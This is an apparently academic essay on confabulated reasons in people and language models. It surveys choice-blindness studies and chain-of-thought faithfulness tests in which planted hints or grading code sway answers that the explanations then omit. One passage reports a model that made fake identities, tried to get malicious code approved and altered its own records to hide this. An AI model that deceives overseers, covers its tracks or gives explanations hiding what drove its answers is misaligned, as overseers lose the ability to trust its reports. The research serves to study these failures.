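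At the end, people rated every face separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Faces they had rejected but believed they had chosen received an average of 5.2, compared with 4.6 for other rejected faces. In earlier research on how choices affect preferences, a later rating that agreed with a choice did not necessarily show a change, because the choice may have revealed a preference that the earlier rating measured badly. This design avoids that problem because the experimenter's card trick determined which face people seemed to have chosen.

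The figure for unnoticed swaps may exaggerate the effect, because people probably miss more swaps when they have little preference to begin with. The 56.6% figure does not have this problem, since it includes the swaps people noticed. But the experiment can't show whether giving reasons changed anyone's preferences. Participants had to explain both the swapped choices and the unswapped ones used for comparison, and believing they had chosen a face might have been enough to make them like it more.

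*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasons. Its two experiments, the first with 140 people, gave participants false feedback about their own political opinions. 1Cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), a short summary of the results, reports that half the participants accepted the false answers as their own. The feedback still influenced their attitudes a week later. Participants who also had to argue for the false answers changed their attitudes more than those who only had to acknowledge them.

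This is the best evidence that giving reasons has an effect of its own. How the effect works is unclear, since people who gave longer explanations did not change their attitudes more, though length is a poor measure of how convincing people find their own arguments. In his doctoral dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also concludes that confabulated reasoning plays an important part in such changes.

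The evidence about voting is mixed. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey to support the opposing side, then asked them to explain these answers. People noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). The procedure also strongly influenced participants' voting intentions, according to Johansson and colleagues. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions when they tried the method in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the change, which suggests that their original opinions had left some trace. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false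 feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

So Strijbos and de Bruin are right that a false explanation can shape the person who gives it, though no one has shown that the change lasts longer than a week or survives a serious temptation to act otherwise. This effect also makes it harder to find out what moved a person in the first place. Queloz counts what people do after an act as evidence of why they did it, but a person who has made up a reason may later act on it *because* he gave it. An editor who wants to know whether the statistics moved her referee would do better to look at how he treated similar flaws before she asked him for his reasons.

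### Why later consistency cannot change the past

Josephine's later purchases cannot make it true that she chose her first pair for its knit. In 2015, Strijbos and de Bruin came close to denying this. They suggested in a note that she might have discovered her preference for the knit at some point during the experiment without fully understanding how. She would then have chosen the pair because she favoured its knit, but only if she discovered the preference in time for it to affect her choice. In that case her explanation was true from the start, and her later purchases are at most evidence for it. If she first noticed the knit when the interviewer asked for a reason, she noticed it too late for it to affect her choice.

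By 2019 De Bruin and Strijbos had accepted the objection, writing that later conduct "cannot post hoc miraculously make a false backward-looking claim true". They now distinguish Josephine's statement during the experiment from later statements of the same type. She has no authority when she says she made that first choice because she liked the knit. But if she keeps buying stockings with that knit, she can earn authority for future statements that she likes it.

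The referee can change in a similar way. Suppose he decided to reject the paper when he saw his rival's name, and noticed the flaw only while writing his report. He then comes to care about the flaw so much that he would withdraw his recommendation if it turned out not to exist. "I stand by the rejection because the statistics are flawed" is now true, even on the causal view, since the flaw keeps him from changing his mind, but "I decided to reject it because the statistics were flawed" is still false. The difference may not matter to an editor who only has to decide whether to publish the paper, but it will matter to one who is investigating unfair reviewing.

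### The referee in four versions

In each version below, the statistics really are flawed, and the referee writes in his report, "I recommend rejection because the statistics are flawed." When the editor later asks what led him to his verdict, the referee answers, "I rejected it because the statistics were flawed." The column for the expressive reading applies Freitag's account to the sentence in the report, and the other columns assess the later answer.

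| What happened | Causal view | Non-causal view | Expressive reading | Commitment view | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The flaw was idle.** He noticed it, but the rivalry alone settled the verdict. He sincerely believes that the flaw did. | False. | For Anscombe, true if he understood himself as rejecting the paper for the flaw. For von Wright, false if that does not fit his other conduct. | Sincere in the ordinary sense, but his recommendation does not rest on the belief he expresses. | Wrong about the past. He loses authority in future if he ignores such flaws in friends' papers. | He is not lying. They disagree about whether his answer is false. |
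| **The rivalry made the flaw operative.** It led him to read closely, and he rejected the paper for what he found. | True, but incomplete if the editor wants to know why he read so closely. | True. The rivalry is a background cause. | Nothing is wrong. The recommendation rests on the belief. | True about the past, but his authority is in doubt if he does not apply the same standard to others. | True and sincere, but misleading if it suggests that the rivalry had no influence. |
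| **He adopted the reason afterwards.** He decided when he saw the name, and found the flaw while writing his report. He now believes that it decided the matter. | False about the decision. The flaw may now be why he stands by it. | For Anscombe, false about the decision. For Ginet, it may be true about sending the report. | Nothing is wrong if the recommendation had come to rest on the flaw when he wrote the sentence. | False about the past, but he can earn authority for similar statements in future. | The flaw was not his reason when he first decided. |
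| **He knows he is covering up.** The rivalry settled the verdict, and he cites the flaw to hide this. | False and insincere. | False and insincere. | Insincere. He expresses a connection that he knows does not exist. | A lie, which later good conduct cannot make true. | Insincere, and false as an account of what led to the verdict. |

The views differ most on the first version. Bortolotti would side with the causal view, since she treats Freya's explanation as inaccurate even though the nightgown is softer. Anscombe can call the referee's answer true only if his own understanding settles what his reason was, which has the same unwelcome result as in Adrian's case. On the commitment view, the causal view is right about the past, but the past matters less. If the referee means to tell the editor what led him to reject the paper, his answer is false, even though his criticism is sound and he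 is sincere.

The referee might instead be offering his reason only as a justification. Bortolotti imagines another shopper, Swati, who takes "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice. Similarly, if an editor wants to know only whether a rejection is defensible, "the statistics are flawed" is a true answer whether or not the flaw led the referee to reject the paper. The answer becomes misleading if he realises that she is asking about his motives but answers as though she were asking about the paper. A self-explanation that cites a sound reason that did not influence the act is therefore false when the speaker offers the reason as what led to the act, but not when he offers it only as a justification.

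The boundary between the first version and the fourth is less sharp than the table suggests. Bortolotti describes a company director who hires a man over an equally good candidate because of a bias she is unaware of. The director may later learn at a training workshop how common such biases are but, because she thinks of herself as fair, still deny that she has one. She believes her explanation of the hire, so she isn't lying, but she has less excuse for it than she had before the workshop.

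A referee who knows he is covering up his motive for rejecting a paper may believe everything he says about the paper itself. He lies only when he says that he rejected it because of its faults. He might also be wrong about his motive. Suppose he thinks he rejected the paper out of spite and cites its statistics to hide this, but the statistics were in fact his reason, and he would have accepted the paper if they had been sound. He would then be telling the editor the truth while trying to deceive her.

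## Does a language model have reasons to report?

In every version of the referee's story, we assume that he can act on a consideration, such as a flaw in the statistics. It is less clear that a language model can. Sandis (2021) raises the question about machines in general in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* A robot's programming and surroundings always help to explain its behaviour, but Sandis asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do.

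Whether a model has reasons affects how we can judge its self-explanations. Suppose a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, and it supports its choice of A, the first option, with a sound argument. If the model were a person, Sandis could say that the position was only a background cause and that the person still acted on the argument as their reason. This defence needs an agent who took the argument to count in favour of A. If models never take anything to count in favour of anything, "I chose A because of this argument" can only be a claim about what caused the answer or a justification of the answer. The position might still have led the model to write the argument, which then produced the answer, but this chain of causes would not show that the model was right about its reason.

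### Explaining machines as we explain people

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we can often explain a machine's decision by attributing reasons to it, without tracing its computations. He has in mind systems such as those that estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Nobody can follow all the steps inside a large neural network or a brain. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know that the council wanted to protect the local parks and believed the ban would do so, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks that if a machine takes over a human job, we should start by expecting the same kind of explanation from it.

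Zerilli relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess computer, for example, is easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its electric currents. Zerilli claims only that something in machines can play the same part in our predictions as beliefs do, not that machines literally have beliefs. In one of his examples, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, lets us predict the classifier's mistakes, and shows that its verdicts were unjustified.

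Zerilli requires the factors in an explanation to have been operative, and he thinks successful predictions verify that they were. But one of his own examples shows that a factor can support accurate predictions without being operative. A system that never receives a prisoner's race may still give scores that an observer can predict from race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in most of the data. Zerilli accepts that citing race as the reason for a score would then be somewhat misleading, though still valuable. Similarly, if the professor in the prompt were always right, "It chooses the option with the best argument" would predict a model's answers very well even if the model simply followed the professor.

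Zerilli also assumes that machines have no ulterior motives, unlike a parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release. This is reasonable for risk-scoring programs but harder to assume about recent language models. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. During a security test, the model created fake identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An observer could not have relied on the model's account of itself, whether or not it had motives.

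Another objection is that people and machines are not equally opaque. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that the comparison overlooks how human explanations regulate later behavior. People who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards, like the imagined shopper who kept buying stockings with the knit she had praised. When a program explains a risk score, the explanation does not change how it will score the next prisoner.

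### What Herbert needs to know

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) begins with Herbert, a personnel manager who uses a program that ranks job applicants. He thinks April, a Black woman, is among the best three, but the program ranks her lower. If the program is biased and Herbert has good grounds to trust it, he may knowingly reject April without being able to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he would not be morally responsible for the discrimination.

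Herbert also can't tell whether he or the program is right when they disagree, unless he knows what its recommendation is based on. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Baum and colleagues therefore think he needs the program's motivating reasons, so that he can weigh them against his own.

They give a *functional* account of these reasons. A piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. An explanation may leave out most of this information, but whatever it includes must have contributed to the recommendation. Even a sound reason would not give Herbert the explanation he needs if it did not contribute. For example, a true list of gaps in April's experience would not show him that the program had marked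 her down for her race.

This is a good argument that Herbert needs to know what was operative, but it is less clear that he needs *reasons*. If he learned that April's postcode and college had lowered her score, this causal fact would be enough to make him suspicious. On the functional account, such facts are reasons by definition, and background causes may be too. For example, the order of the options is information in a model's prompt and can help determine the answer, but we would not normally call it the model's reason for choosing A.

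Baum and colleagues' discussion of *disablers*, facts that stop something else from counting as a reason, suggests a narrower account. In their example, April's Yale degree would normally count in her favour, but the university admitted her after her mother paid a bribe, so the program no longer treats the degree as a reason to hire her. The same idea could apply to the professor's remark. An expert's opinion is some evidence for B, so a model might treat it as a reason. Suppose the experimenter adds that the professor was talking about a different question. If the remark stops influencing the answer, the model is treating it much as a sensible person treats testimony. The remark is acting more like an item's position on a table if its influence stays the same.

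Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. He considers two families of views about what it is to explain something by an agent's reasons, and argues that neither fits the methods that engineers use to explain opaque models:

- On *causal or dispositional* views, a motivating reason involves an attitude of taking something to count in favour of a decision. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude.
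- On *interpretative* views, an explanation by reasons shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed good, and the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks that opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.

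He recommends calling the results causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and trust the systems more than they should. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, suggests instead that explanations of AI might improve if they moved from causes to reasons.

Graff's argument is convincing about methods like the one that exposed the wolf classifier. Highlighting the snow in a picture shows what affected the verdict, but the question of what the classifier saw in the snow has no answer. Unlike the classifier, a language model can answer a user's further questions. Those answers satisfy Graff's interpretative condition only if they are accurate, and the fact that the model gives an answer doesn't show that it is accurate.

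His causal objection depends on how much "taking something to count in favour" requires. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a similar dispute about reasoning. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Others reply that this would exclude animal reasoning and much unconscious reasoning. If a less demanding kind of taking is enough for animals, it would be arbitrary to demand more of models. But anyone who lowers the requirement must still explain why an item's position does not meet it too. Sensitivity to disablers is one possible answer.

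### What a model is doing when it answers

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tries to be as generous to models as he can by adopting a "shallow" theory of belief. On this theory, having a belief means being disposed to respond in the right ways, whatever is going on inside. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where a reader called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. The answers were consistent, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without crediting the model with a belief about Balzac's wedding.

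Frankish credits a language model with only one basic desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*, in which each move is a reply that would be cooperative by human standards. People talk to inform, warn or persuade one another because they have needs that others can help them meet, and he sees no such needs in a language model. On his account, the model said "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move, and it believed that partly because it believed Balzac was married there.

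So Frankish does give models reasons, though of a limited kind. If a model answers B because it believes the figures support B, its belief about the figures is part of its reason. But agreeing with a professor, or giving a respectable argument when a user asks for one, might also seem a good move in the chat game. Frankish holds that models don't assert or advise, so on his view a false self-explanation would not be a lie, or even a false assertion. But the sentence would still be false, and he warns that users who mistake the game for cooperative conversation may accept what they read too readily.

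The philosopher Robert Brandom requires more of anyone who gives a reason. In his view, a speaker who asserts something takes on a *commitment* that other people can hold them to. Others can point out what follows from it and what conflicts with it. A speaker who cannot deal with a conflict loses the *entitlement* to the claim and should withdraw it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to a short conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025.

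Muhammad asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model replied that these companions could give lonely people "genuine comfort" but carried risks, so governments should regulate rather than ban them. He then asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting". It called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, comparing the case with social media. Finally, he asked it to suppose long-term studies had found that these companions made people more withdrawn and damaged their mental health. The model said this conflicted with its earlier claim and would make a ban easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how to revise a view than at revising one.

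This is one conversation, and he admits that the standard is strict and that people often fail it too. The test of withdrawal also shows less than he suggests. Because the studies were only hypothetical, "if the data showed this, a ban might be justified" was arguably the right reply. A fairer test would give the model real evidence against something it had said. But unlike a referee who has conceded a point to his editor, a model that withdrew the claim might make it again the next day, because a new conversation normally starts without the text of the old one.

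Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, goes further and argues that models neither own their outputs as commitments nor produce them under the guidance of reasons. These claims are separate, because a system might respond to reasons even if it cannot answer for what it says. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current models arguably do respond to reasons in the weak sense that, in at least some alternative situation, they would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. Meeting this low standard does not show whether a model gave a particular answer in response to reasons.

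Keshet also argues that random variation in a model's output does not amount to choice. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score, and the program then often picks one partly at random. If the scores slightly favour A but the draw produces B, the model may go on to explain why B is right. That explanation may correctly report why B scored well, but it cannot explain why the answer was B rather than A, because only the draw explains that. This limits what a model can truthfully claim when it explains a close decision, but considerations may still have helped determine the scores.

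### Neurons that speak for a conclusion

Another approach is to look for reasons inside the network. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each neuron as a reason that favours some propositions and opposes others. A neuron is a small unit that takes a numerical value called its activation. Its *reasons vector* is the list of its activations across a set of sample cases, such as pictures of handwritten digits with their correct labels.

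Let *b*(*w*) be the probability one gives to case *w* before looking at the neuron, and *x*(*w*) the neuron's activation in that case. A proposition *A*, such as "the picture shows a 3", is the set of cases in which it is true. Taking the neuron into account changes its probability to

$$b_x(A) = \frac{\sum_{w \in A} e^{x(w)}\, b(w)}{\sum_{w} e^{x(w)}\, b(w)}.$$

The strength with which the neuron speaks for *A* is half the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds:

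$$D = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{b_x(A)\,/\,b_x(\text{not } A)}{b(A)\,/\,b(\text{not } A)}.$$

For example, take four equally likely pictures, two of which show a 3. If a neuron has activation 1 for those two and 0 for the others, the probability of a 3 rises from 50% to about 73%, and the strength is 0.5. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the proposition.

Hornischer and Leitgeb then changed the activations to see whether the network used this information. In a network that recognizes digits, they reversed the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. This changed the answer every time for every digit except 1. Steering the network towards a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

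They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In its last layer, they reversed the five values that most strongly supported the correct answer and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. This flipped 97.9% of correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of correct "negative" ones.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that help to decide whether an internal state represents something: it must carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information. Hornischer and Leitgeb provide evidence of both. The strengths show what the activations indicate, and the interventions show that changing them changes the answer. (Reversing an activation pushes it well past its average, so the result shows more clearly that these neurons *can* control the answer than how much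 they normally do.)

The method does not yet find motivating reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb say they are modelling reasons for belief, not reasons for action. What they found in the language model was also closer to a verdict than to a reason for one. For example, one review calls a film short on wit and full of laboured jokes. A person who classed it as negative might give those complaints as her reason, but the neurons indicate only that the sentence is negative. Because experimenters choose the propositions, they could look instead for neurons that support "the review complains about the jokes", and check whether reversing them changes the answer. If it did, they would have shown that the network contains this evidence and uses it. This would already be a motivating reason on the functional account of Baum and colleagues, but not on Graff's causal family of views, unless something also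 showed that the model took the complaint to support its answer.

### A model that carries out its own plan

Language models seem most likely to have Anscombe's practical knowledge, which is what people know without observation about what they are doing and why, when they write a plan and then follow it. Many language models now work as *agents*, which can run programs and use other tools as well as write text. Suppose an agent writes that it will delete the duplicate entries in a company's accounts so that the totals come out right, and then starts deleting them. Its plan has the same structure as the explanation Anscombe's man at the pump gives, since each step is for the sake of a later one. If a user asks halfway through why it is deleting an entry, it can answer from the plan without examining what it has done so far.

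A plan written in advance can be read before the agent acts, so it avoids a problem that affects later reports. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model may say 7. To test whether it had already chosen 7, one can repeat the conversation with no randomness until the last reply, so that the model is in the same state each time, and then let the last reply vary. The model can give different numbers, so it had not settled on one beforehand. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason for it, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier *deferred commitment*.

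The plan may still have no influence on what the agent does. *Against Coercion* points out that a language model can produce a thorough analysis and remain passive, whereas every animal that can plan can also act. One sign that a plan guides the agent is that the agent corrects its actions to fit the plan. If it deletes a genuine entry and then restores it, the plan is working like the list that Anscombe's shopper carries. If it instead rewrites the plan to include the entry, the plan is working like the detective's record. This sign is not enough alone, because a thermostat also corrects the temperature and not its own setting. The evidence would be stronger if the agent stopped deleting entries on learning that the totals were already right, which would suggest that it was deleting them for the sake of the totals.

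Frankish's account of human reasoning helps explain what such an agent would have gained. People use sentences they have accepted to guide what they do. Someone who has decided to avoid monosodium glutamate, and who accepts that certain crackers contain it, leaves the crackers alone. In 2024 Frankish thought that language models lacked this ability because they only shuffled sentences and did nothing further with the results. An agent that acts on its plan does use its results. He also said that we attribute many desires to people because their talk is connected with so much other behaviour, and agents now give us more of that behaviour to interpret.

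Others would deny that the plan expresses the agent's own purpose. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin considers a system an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal, which many systems built on language models arguably do. Butlin thinks that desires require more, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, but most of these systems get their goals from their designers. *Enactivists*, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves, set a higher standard. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply this standard to current language models and conclude that the models are not agents.

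On the enactivist view, the model has no motivating reasons to report. Butlin's point about desires supports a weaker conclusion, because a goal that comes from someone else can still give a person a reason. A bookkeeper may delete a duplicate entry to get the totals right, even if only her employer cares about them. An agent could do the same, at least in a functional sense.

Even then, the plan would not settle the agent's reason. Suppose the agent deletes both duplicates and genuine entries, all of which were making an automatic check fail. The plan refers only to the totals, so relying on it to identify the agent's reason raises the same difficulty as with Adrian's gift. The company could learn more by running the task again on a copy of the accounts with the check switched off and seeing which entries the agent deletes.

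## Tests of whether an explanation names a hidden influence

A company can test whether an automatic check is causing its agent's deletions only if it already suspects the check. Researchers who test models' explanations usually avoid this problem by running a *hint test*, in which they add an influence themselves. They then know at least one thing that affected the answer and can see whether the explanation mentions it.

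### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical hint test on 498 multiple-choice questions, which ranged from undergraduate subjects to graduate-level science. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the hint favoured.
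4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is a fraction:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hinted option, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hinted option}}$$

If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80 of those cases, the rate is 40%. Young calls this a faithfulness rate, but "disclosure rate" describes it better, because the figure does not measure whether the stated reasons affected the answer. The third step removes cases in which the hint may have made no difference, but some coincidences can remain, because a model asked the same question twice sometimes gives different answers.

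Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. Turpin's summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reports that such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. The reasoning also changed to support the favoured option, often plausibly, by exploiting an ambiguity in the question or including a mistake near the end, and it did not mention the pattern in the examples.

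Turpin points out that passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the test checks for only one influence.

### How often models mention the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including the user's own guess, an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have already given the answer, and grading code that accepted only one option. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

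DeepSeek-R1 had much higher rates in other studies. It described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the language model he used to judge the reasoning may have counted more statements as acknowledgements.

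The measured rate of acknowledgement depends on how acknowledgement is judged. Young classified the same 10,276 changed answers in two ways. One method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and found an acknowledgement of the professor hint in 97.3% of cases. The other used a judge that required the reasoning to depend on the hint, and found an acknowledgement in only 53.9%. Most of the chains of thought therefore mentioned the professor, but many did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

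*Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a replication of the Chen study by a researcher using automated tools from Redwood Research, shows how hard these judgements can be. ("CoT" means chain of thought.) One question described an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, knowing that she will die without it. The prompt also contained grading code that accepted only one answer, asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal, and it ended with that view. It mentioned the code several times and at one point rejected relying on it. Its reply then recommended a guardian, on the grounds that she was old and isolated and the decision was irreversible. One judge model counted this as disclosure because the code appeared in the reasoning and seemed to explain the switch. An older judge did not, because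 DeepSeek-R1 had argued against using the code.

Anyone who read only the reply would have seen a respectable argument and no mention of the code. Such omissions seem to be common. Young searched for key words and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility, which leaves the user equally uninformed about the hint, is that a final answer is usually a short argument for the chosen option, and the hint is not part of that argument.

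Training may encourage such omissions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the study that used the professor's opinion, also asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses to the same question, one that described the hint's influence and one that did not. GPT-4o preferred the response that did not between 74% and 84% of the time, depending on which model wrote the responses. The samples were small, but developers often train models on ratings of this kind, and a model trained on these would learn to omit the hint's influence.

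### Newer models and questions without hints

*Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints on some questions. This contradicts what Anthropic wrote in several 2025 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that hint tests had become uninformative because its newer models seldom used the hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the models most swayed by wrong hints, but they rarely mentioned the hints they followed, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. The developers of the newest closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, so some of the hints missing from the summaries may have been mentioned in the full text.

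A disclosure rate covers only answers that a planted hint has already changed, so it does not measure how often hidden influences affect answers in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences without planting any. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. For the first question it compared the hemispheres, and for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

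GPT-4o-mini showed a consistent bias of this kind on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed a quarter of the hints it followed, so a model can often fail to disclose an influence that researchers plant and still rarely show this bias. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, but they think a bias towards yes or no explains the pattern better.

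### Words that change the answer

A second kind of test, introduced in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023), inserts a word into the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the story says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. An explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

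Unlike a professor's remark or a black square beside an option, an inserted word can change the facts of the case being judged. Secrecy is some evidence about Jordan's motives, so an explanation that omits it may leave out one of the model's reasons, at least in the functional sense. A black square is not evidence of anything, so it would be at most a background cause.

A model could pass the original version of this test by mentioning every word in the question. Later versions therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Suppose that the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it in *a* cases, and that it changed the answer without a mention in *b* cases. Among the cases where the answer stayed the same, *c* explanations mention the insertion and *d* do not. The score is the correlation between influence and mention:

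$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

For example, if 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer, a model that mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others scores 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero.

Cheah and colleagues used this idea to train two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They first taught the models, from examples, to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still left out the influences they had learned to detect. The researchers then tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several explanations and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not.

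This worked better, raising the two models' scores from near zero to 0.536 and 0.404 on inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to a different kind of influence. The highest score on a kind of influence the model hadn't been trained on was 0.178, from a model trained on inserted words and tested on users' hints. This is a serious limit, because developers can't train a model on every influence it might encounter.

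The scores also leave some doubt about what the models learned. Cheah and colleagues used the models' answers from before training to determine which insertions mattered, and did not measure how much training changed those answers. Their software counted a mention whenever the inserted word appeared in the explanation, whatever the explanation said about it. The models also wrote these explanations after answering, so they might have learned which sorts of words tend to sway them, as an observer could, without any record of what happened on a particular question. Explanations based on such learning would still give users information they need.

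### Do explanations have to mention every influence?

Hint tests rest on the assumption that leaving out a cause counts against an explanation, even if the reasons it gives are sound and the model used them. Turpin divides the basis of an answer into the written reasoning and whatever led the model to write it. A hint often belongs to the second part, which readers can't see.

*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* explains how this can happen. As a model reasons, it repeatedly chooses which point to raise next, and each point supports one option or another. A hint can slightly bias many of these choices while every step still looks plausible. The steps may all have helped produce the answer, which would make this a case of mediation. Similarly, a referee whose rivalry led him to the flaw he acted on would fail a hint test if he cited only the flaw. On the causal view, though,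 he would have given his reason correctly.

In *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects to the assumption. He argues that any nontrivial decision depends on a huge number of factors. People are unaware of many of them and would need too many words to list the rest, so we don't expect their explanations to be complete. The shoppers, for example, never mentioned the position of the stockings. He sees no reason to expect more of a language model. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* similarly calls consistent faithfulness "a very high bar". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, prefers to treat the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story about how the model reached its answer.

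Nostalgebraist first supported his objection by saying that the biases in Turpin's experiments changed the models' answers while their reasoning stayed roughly the same. He later added a note calling this description confused. The reasoning changed too, which if anything helps his objection, because the models may then have relied on the reasons they gave.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, defend a stricter standard because of how people use chains of thought. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought explicitly treat them as a way to interpret a model, including papers on medicine, law and autonomous systems. A text that misrepresents how a model reached its conclusion is dangerous in such settings, even if the omission is natural. Barez and colleagues would keep chains of thought for communication but want independent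 checks before anyone treats them as accounts of what produced an answer.

The comparison with people doesn't excuse every omission. For example, journals ask referees to declare a rivalry with an author because editors would otherwise trust the report too much. Turpin suggests that models may omit causes partly because they learn from human explanations, which often omit them too, but this wouldn't make the models' explanations any more reliable.

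Whether an omission matters depends largely on what it leads the reader to expect. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that her doctor suspects gout, and asks for its opinion. It replies that she has gout and gives a good argument from her symptoms, without mentioning the doctor's opinion. She thinks two sources have independently reached the same diagnosis. But if the chatbot would have named a different illness had she not told it what the doctor suspected, its reply is not independent support for the diagnosis. She is wrong about what would have changed the answer, even if every statement about her symptoms is true and the argument helped produce the reply.

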